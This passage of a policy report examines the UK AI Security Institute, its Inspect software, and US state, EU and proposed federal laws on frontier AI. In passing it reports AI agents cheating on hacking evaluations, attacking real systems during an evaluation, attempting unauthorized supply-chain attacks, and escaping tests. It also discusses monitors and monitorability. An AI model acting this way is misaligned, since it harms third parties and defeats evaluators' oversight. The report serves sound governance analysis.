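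Sunak's government founded the institute that November but didn't make it a regulator. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, sets out its job, which is to build up evidence on the risks of advanced AI and to provide "technical tools for governance and regulation".

The institute hired quickly, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it paid less than the companies did. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, close to the developers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

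The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on February 14, 2025. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* describes this as narrowing the institute's remit toward security risks and away from subjects such as algorithmic bias. The institute's research has stayed broader than that suggests. Its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes later studies of chatbots that flatter their users, voters who ask AI about politics, and how much AI speeds up common work tasks.

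The institute is well funded for a body of its kind. It probably has a budget of somewhat less than $90 million a year and at least 90 people, judging by Transformer's July 2026 comparison of it with the NIST center.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give early access to models, disclose incidents, or act when the institute's safety assessment differs from their own. A company could therefore release a model that the institute had found dangerous, even if the institute had full access to it.

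The UK institute has tried to make access more secure through partnerships. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft on May 5, 2026, the same day the NIST center announced its own agreement with Microsoft.

These arrangements didn't stop the White House from trying to delay the institute's access to new models. In late September 2026, Politico reported that the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: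 "Because they're American companies".

The administration soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of October 11 that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted.

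A British law might not have prevented this. The Commons committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company caught between that law and a White House request might delay its British launch.

### Inspect

The institute also influences how others test models, which doesn't require access to anything. In April 2024 it made Inspect, the software it uses for its own evaluations, free for anyone to use and modify.

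An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, a description of how the model should attempt them (including any tools it may use), and a scoring rule. The software runs the model, grades the results and saves a log of what the model wrote and did.

People who use Inspect follow some good practices without reading any guidance. Its standard scoring functions report a standard error next to the accuracy, so evaluators see how uncertain a score is even if they have never read NIST's AI 800-3. The logs let colleagues check how a model got its answers, which matters because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skills, and NIST had to examine records of this kind to discover that GPT-5 had looked up answers online.

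Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute has kept adding to Inspect, publishing dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and a toolkit for isolating AI agents in August 2025. In June 2026 it released an "Engineering Playbook" containing more of the software behind its research.

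This is a stronger form of adoption than most written guidance can show, because people who run the software follow the practices built into it. However, the known users are mainly evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say Inspect could also become the standard tool for AI companies if the government keeps funding it. Inspect also doesn't check whether a test is any good. Alder, the imaginary AI company, could use it to run 200 questions that are far too easy and get a precise but useless score.

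### The October 2026 statement

On September 22, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute published its plan for contributing to this on October 12, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

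The institute's main concern was that AI had improved faster than several of the practices people use to manage its risks and oversee it. It added that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise describes gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

The UK institute built its reputation on testing models shortly before release. But a research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out much of the break-in at Hugging Face. A pre-release test would have come too late, if it happened at all. Best practice for training and internal testing could cover such a model, though only if the developer chose to follow it.

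The institute had recently learned the same lesson from one of its own tests. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations during an evaluation of hacking skills. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so they didn't have to break out of anything. In a small number of runs, they used that access against real systems.

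It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, changed how it worked. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes:

- tighter controls on agents' access to the internet
- monitoring of tests in real time
- a review of how it designs tests and the environments in which they run

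By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations. These changes are concrete examples of the controls a developer's own test team might need, and they closely resemble the American agencies' advice on preparation and detection.

The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. It has no power to mandate anything, so it gave nothing up by writing this, but the sentence probably reassured developers, whose consent it needs, and perhaps the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the NIST center to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, and the statement appeared one day after the Telegraph reported that the White House had relented. The access dispute probably didn't prompt the statement, because Burnham had made his commitment two days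 before Politico's story.

### From best practice to a standard

The institute hopes that best practice developed with companies "could later inform formal technical standards", but a practice could stall at several points before then.

Suppose the institute and Alder want to know how well Alder's monitor catches agents that exceed their instructions. They mix 100 recordings of misbehaving agents into 10,000 ordinary ones, and the monitor flags 83 of the 100. Two other developers try the same method, and one finds that the result depends heavily on how obvious the misbehavior is. The institute then publishes the method as best practice, with advice on choosing the recordings.

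Nobody has written a standard yet. A standards organization such as the British Standards Institution or its international counterpart would first have to take up the method, and its members, including Alder's competitors, would have to agree on the text. They might agree that companies should measure how much their monitors catch but refuse to set a minimum.

The institute can help most with the early steps, because it has access to several developers and can try a method at each. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, the kind of experiment a standards committee would have trouble arranging.

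### What has happened since

By early December, no developer seems to have publicly committed to following the institute's statement. The closest is OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a post from three weeks earlier that called for common measurements and shared ways of reporting incidents. The post supports the general idea but can't count as a response. One of its headings was "The United States should lead", so OpenAI may welcome shared standards without wanting a British body to take charge of them.

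The institute has continued to publish related technical work. On October 23 it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack during the institute's August incident. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.) Three days later it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models made them safer with little collateral damage, but that further training might undo the effect.

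The AI Security Institute returned to monitoring on December 2. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the "monitorability" of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Good monitoring can catch an agent's mistakes or unauthorized actions in time for a person or an automatic safeguard to step in.

The institute warned that many monitoring techniques are new and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. This is a good reason to start with best practice, because a formal standard that takes three years to write might require a technique that no longer works by the time the standard is published.

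### The international network

The institute has also worked with other governments from the beginning. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models together, share access and exchange staff. The two institutes published results from joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 a month later.

The wider network dates from the same year. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as its British and American members had done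 a year earlier.

The new name fits its work fairly well. In July 2025 the institute reported on a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, to improve methods for testing agents in different fields. When members met in Seoul a year later, they were still discussing open questions about evaluating agents. By then they had finished their first best-practice document, which covers automated evaluation and builds on NIST's AI 800-2.

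Members have good reason to spend time on methods, because two competent institutes can test the same model and describe it quite differently. The NIST center rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening. The UK institute tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 only on hacking. It found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had narrowed since most of 2025, when it was six to ten months.

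The two results are compatible, because the center combined five subjects. But hacking was one of V4's weakest areas in the center's tests, so one would expect the British estimate to be higher than eight months. The two bodies probably differed in the tasks they chose, the models they compared or how long they let each model work.

AI Security Institute research in 2026 found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. If one country stops an agent after an hour and another lets it run overnight, they are measuring different things, even if both use Inspect.

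Language is another difficulty for a network with members from Kenya to South Korea. Kimi K2 repeated Chinese government talking points much more often in Chinese than in English, so a tester who used only one language would have missed the pattern.

A government that wants to compare its results with another's needs the test settings and the model's individual answers as well as the score. Shared software helps because it records them in the same format.

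### The UK institute and the NIST center

| | UK institute | NIST center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding, 2026 | Probably a little under $90 million | Less than $15 million |
| Staff | At least 90 | About 30 |
| Place in government | Directorate of a ministry | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Public results on American models | Regular, by name | Few since 2024, mostly as comparisons |
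| Ties to developers | Voluntary access, research partnerships | Voluntary testing agreements |

The UK institute published about 40 posts between February and October 2026, including evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Days after the White House asked OpenAI to withhold new models, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The timing suggests that the institute did not delay the finding to protect its access to models.

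The institute's independence from British ministers is harder to show. It has no statute of its own, so a minister could probably redirect or close it about as easily as a commerce secretary could close the NIST center. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to Computer Weekly. That gives the institute influence in government but makes it harder for the public to tell its technical judgment from government policy.

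The same problem arose on November 30, when Prime Minister Burnham's office published a letter to him from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. That day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning may well be right, but it also suited the Prime Minister. A published finding that embarrassed him would be better evidence of the institute's independence.

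No known interference by the British government with the institute compares with the Trump administration's interventions at the NIST center. The institute has also survived a change of governing party.

### Can it judge its own advice?

The institute both tests developers and advises them. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the institute's 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic was meant to teach governments about the dangers of AI and to help the companies make their products more secure.

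Independence rules generally stop financial auditors from auditing an accounting system they designed for a client, because they would be checking their own work. The institute has a similar problem when it tests safeguards it recommended. Suppose the institute advises Alder to have a second AI model read the written reasoning of Alder's agents, and Alder builds the monitor. If the institute's testers later find a way around the monitor, they also have to report that their colleagues' advice was poor. Even honest testers might miss a weakness, because they learned to think about monitors from the same people who wrote the advice.

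The institute's defenders can reply that its advice is good because it also does the testing. Its testers learned where OpenAI's safeguards were weak by attacking them. Few people have the skills for either testing or advising, and a separate team of advisers who never saw the attacks would probably give worse advice. The institute also doesn't license models, so it has no official approval to defend. It disclosed its August incident even though the incident reflected poorly on a body that advises others on safe testing.

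This reply is convincing while the advice remains informal, but it will become less so if best practice turns into a standard that companies must meet to win contracts, because a bad result would then cast doubt on the standard as well. Raconteur already says the institute provides a "trusted vendor" stamp for models, though the institute doesn't certify them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan would partly separate the roles. The institute would help write requirements for testing the AI used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body would certify private firms that met them. Those firms would do the testing and wouldn't have to defend the institute's advice. But the plan also relies on firms using the institute's software and hiring people trained on it, so they could easily miss the same problems as the institute.

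Another member of the international network, such as the Japanese or Singaporean institute, could test Alder's monitor more independently. It would have no stake in the British advice and might try attacks that the British team hadn't considered. Alder would have to agree to give a second government access, and after September it might want to ask the White House first.

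## Laws that refer to standards and frameworks

The UK institute has said it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers, but a legislature can make voluntary guidance legally binding, with or without the help of the body that wrote it. In the United States, the states have gone furthest. California, New York and Illinois now regulate frontier frameworks, and Texas protects some companies that follow NIST's guidance. None of these laws gives NIST an enforcement role.

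### What California asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the law's duties fall on frontier model developers whose gross annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

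The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires these companies to write, publish and follow a frontier framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that it must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

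The law requires a developer only to describe its approach to national and international standards. A developer could write that it had studied NIST's drafts and found most of them unsuitable for its models, and it would arguably have complied. Summaries of the law sometimes make the duty sound stricter. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, for example, says that frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards.

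The law doesn't name NIST in this duty either. AI 800-1 and the ten practices for incidents with AI agents are agency guidance, not formal consensus standards, so a developer might argue that it doesn't have to mention them. A cautious company would probably mention them anyway, because a regulator could cite them as evidence of best practice.

### From a recommendation to a penalty

Suppose Alder, the imaginary AI company, has revenue of $2 billion. It decides to follow the advice in the ten practices to involve senior executives in restarting agents after an incident, so in January it adds a sentence to its framework: "After a control incident, no test resumes until the chief security officer has approved the restart in writing." It publishes the new version and its reasons for the change, as California requires within 30 days of any material modification.

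In March an agent escapes from a test at Alder. An engineer with a deadline fixes the hole and restarts the test without asking anyone, and nothing else goes wrong. Alder has still broken California law, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. He only has to show that Alder published a rule and didn't follow it, not that the restart was dangerous or that the federal advice was sound.

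NIST would have no role in the case. Even if NIST withdrew the ten practices the next day, the sentence in Alder's framework would still bind Alder until Alder removed it.

The attorney general's main difficulty would be finding out about the restart. The most likely source would be an employee, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations. When outsiders suspect a violation, the dispute tends to be about wording. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the relevant wording ambiguous.

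If Alder's framework had said that "senior staff consider relevant federal guidance before restarting tests", the attorney general would have had almost no case. Because SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking precise promises but not for making vague ones, it gives them a reason to copy NIST's general principles into their frameworks and leave out the specific steps.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the main gap in current American law is that nothing requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. California requires a company that retreats from its commitments to publish a justification, which makes the retreat visible but doesn't prevent it.

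### Federal guidance in place of a state report

SB 53 can also give federal guidance legal effect more directly. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. If the developer later fails to meet that document's standards, it violates California law, even if compliance is voluntary under federal law.

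California doesn't appear to have designated any document yet. The ten practices are an obvious candidate, but version 1.0 recommends notifying the government without setting a deadline, so it is hardly equivalent to a 15-day rule. If the agencies put a ten-day deadline in the next version, California could accept it. A developer that chose this option and reported on day 12 would then face a state penalty for missing a deadline that is voluntary under the federal document.

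The voluntary federal guidance also covers a broader range of loss-of-control incidents than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Alder's agent caused a control incident under the federal guidance when it logged in to the freight company Birch's servers. But Alder probably wouldn't have had to report it to California unless the agent had also deceived Alder to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face may have fallen outside the state's definition for the same reason.

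### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

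The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and removed the rule on releases. New York can fine a company for reporting late, but the amended act doesn't forbid a company to release a dangerous model that it has described honestly.

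*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Frontier frameworks, for example, began as a company practice, and three states now require them. The influence ran mostly from companies to legislatures, and it is hard to see what part NIST played.

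Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't make them hire one.

Auditors in Illinois may have an easier job than those hired under the White House accord if companies write precise frameworks. An auditor who reads Alder's sentence about restarts can ask for the list of control incidents and the matching approvals. If both are complete, the NIST center's recommendation will have reached the highest grade of adoption, a check by an outsider. But if a framework commits senior staff only to "consider relevant federal guidance", an auditor can check very little.

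### A defense in Texas

Texas uses NIST's work to protect companies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids several uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Penalties for a violation that a company can't cure range from $80,000 to $200,000.

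A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, the 2024 supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognized framework also meets the compliance requirement. Compliance alone is not enough if an official finds the violation first.

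Suppose a company's chatbot has been encouraging teenagers to injure themselves. The company has a good defense if its own reviewers find this in a monthly check that is part of a program following NIST's profile, but the program helps much less if a journalist finds it first.

The defense probably matters little to frontier developers. Most of the Texas prohibitions apply only to intentional conduct, so a developer whose model causes harm by accident may not need a defense. The law also has little to do with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The defense may still encourage ordinary businesses to use the profile, but the profile suggests more than 200 actions and the law doesn't say how many a business must take for "substantial" compliance.

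The Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's framework, so NIST can change the law's defense by editing the framework. Whoever directs NIST therefore has influence over the defense too. The 2025 AI Action Plan, for example, includes an instruction for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### A code with a law behind it

The European Union set obligations before issuing detailed guidance. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of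 California's threshold.

These duties take up only a few paragraphs, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how companies could meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and is often more specific than American guidance. For example, a developer should send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

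A company that signs the code gets an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, focuses on whether the company follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them, so it can expect more questions. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance. The Act reserves a legal presumption of conformity for companies that follow formal European standards.

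Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the European code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Yet Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord, which Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The two companies' reasons may have been partly political, but refusing the code would not have freed them from their duties under the Act.

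The code has also spread beyond Europe. METR (2025) released a sample framework that developers can adapt. It is based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter and partly on SB 53, so it would be a convenient starting point for a company that had to comply with both. METR warned that it didn't think the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, 3% would be $60 million, 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models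 that were on the market before August 2025.

An amendment to the Act came into force six days before these powers began. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office more responsibility for products that a company builds on its own model.

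The AI Office can therefore compel a developer to hand over a model for testing, which neither the NIST center nor the UK institute can do. American guidance may influence how the office runs these tests, because the EU belongs to the international network whose best-practice document builds on NIST's AI 800-2. That draft is not binding in the United States, but it could help shape compulsory evaluations in Europe.

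### The Great American AI Act

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give federal bodies similar powers. The NIST center would have the largest role under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would establish the center by statute, authorize $100 million a year for three years, more than six times its 2026 budget, and guarantee its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy.

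The center would continue to write voluntary guidance. Like California's law, the draft requires companies to explain how their frameworks incorporate national standards. It also requires them to comply with the frameworks they publish. After consulting the center's director, the Commerce Secretary could set binding rules on how developers assess and limit catastrophic risks, which could include thresholds.

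Private "independent verification organizations" would do most of the checking. The center would license them, set rules on conflicts of interest, read their reports, and revoke a license if an organization did poor work. Every developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one for an audit twice a year and give it unredacted records.

Besides comparing a company's conduct with its promises, the auditors would judge whether its safeguards were adequate, which the state laws don't require. The draft considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways.

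This test could be very permissive. Suppose Alder's model speeds up medical research enough to save an expected 20 lives a year, but might also help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. If auditors compare only expected lives, the model passes as long as the annual chance of the attack is below 2%, because 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. Few people would accept a one-in-50 chance of such an attack every year. Auditors could give disasters extra weight, but the draft doesn't tell them to. They would also have trouble estimating either the benefit or the risk.

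The center could require additional audits and refer a case to the US attorney general, but it couldn't fine a developer or block a release. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. If Alder went 30 days without hiring an auditor, it could owe $30 million. State attorneys general could also sue if they had opted in to the system.

In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, which would probably suspend much of SB 53 and its counterparts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal commentary, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but argues that it does more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law.

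The provision establishing the center would expire after three years, along with the audits, unless Congress renewed them. On June 25, the House science committee advanced a bill from Obernolte to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Later proposals

In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which would move the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, license the auditors and receive incident reports. The summary describes no role for the NIST center in this work.

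Unlike the June draft, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order, and the secretary would have to justify it. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day for each violation.

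These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out using export controls for that purpose, so a developer in Anthropic's position in June 2026 would at least get written reasons and a hearing. The bill would override fewer state laws than the draft. It would bar new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

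Senators have separately pursued mandatory rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On September 29, the day of the White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of frontier models mandatory. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the government requests early access and developers can decline. A week later, Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles for legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

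*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would treat AI more like nuclear material. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

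Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large banks, with full access to models and facilities. They could examine safeguards during training, before a mistake became expensive to fix. Under this plan, NIST would gain real influence over binding rules but share it with agencies that have more money and political power.

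The proposal is much vaguer about how companies would be made to comply. It doesn't identify who would employ the examiners or explicitly give them the power to stop a release. The penalties it describes are in a section on military and intelligence AI, where a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability. The proposal doesn't specify what would happen if Alder sold only to hospitals and ignored an examiner's advice.

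| Proposal | Who would set standards | Who would test | Who could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary, for developers; NIST center, for auditors | Licensed private auditors; the center could also run evaluations | US and state attorneys general, through the courts; the center could order extra audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Licensed private auditors | Commerce Secretary, through emergency orders; US and state attorneys general |
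| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November 2026 | NIST with energy, defense, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Unclear, except for civil liability in military and intelligence work |

### Should a technical body's guidance bind?

Companies have good reasons to want clear law. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases based on criteria it had not specified. Under a published rule, Alder could learn the government's requirements before training a model, and could go to court if officials asked for more.

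The current mix of promises and laws also discourages companies from making promises. In November, after large Democratic gains in the midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check them against state law and what they had told Congress. This is sensible legal advice, but a company that follows it may publish a weaker framework. A binding minimum would help, because companies couldn't avoid it by promising less.

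In September, a coalition that included ARI asked Senate leaders for such a minimum. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the coalition said it wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set enforceable standards and require independent audits, with states free to add stricter rules.

The main technical objection is that much of the existing guidance, including AI 800-1, isn't ready to be law. Developers' own proposals have the same problem. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out a federal framework. Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision critique from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that some of the framework's key requirements depended on methods that don't yet exist. Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was more confident about some parts of its own federal proposal than others.

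Unsettled evaluation methods are a reason to be selective about what the law makes binding. A maximum score on a benchmark depends on such a method, unlike a duty to report an incident or to let an auditor see the records.

Cooperation is harder to predict. OpenAI might have been more guarded with the UK institute's testers in 2025 if each finding could have led to a fine. But the European experience suggests that binding rules don't drive most developers away, since nearly all the large ones signed the code knowing that fines would follow. OpenAI also keeps asking for legislation, and in October it urged governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. But a company that sincerely supports such a law may still hesitate to show a regulator its worst test results.

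The June draft tries to protect cooperation by barring governments from regulating companies on the basis of information the companies share with the center. The idea is good, but the wording may be too broad. The center would also receive the auditors' reports, and a developer's lawyer could argue that the attorney general may not use those either. Congress could limit the protection to results from voluntary tests.

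Making NIST's guides binding would also change how NIST writes them. If a sentence in a guide could cost Alder $1 million a day, Alder and its competitors would send lawyers to argue about it, and drafts would take even longer to finish. Scientists at the center might also start to favor recommendations that would survive a lawsuit over ones that would reveal more flaws.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can turn a recommendation into a rule. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to be candid with investigators. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar but weaker separation, because the NIST center and the new under secretary would both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who would also sign the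 emergency orders.

The board can't write rules, but unlike the NIST center, it can subpoena evidence, so its investigations don't depend on a company's goodwill. Congress could give the center a comparable power to demand models for testing and leave the rules and penalties to someone else. Developers would probably still give less help than OpenAI gave the British testers, but the center could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the next model.
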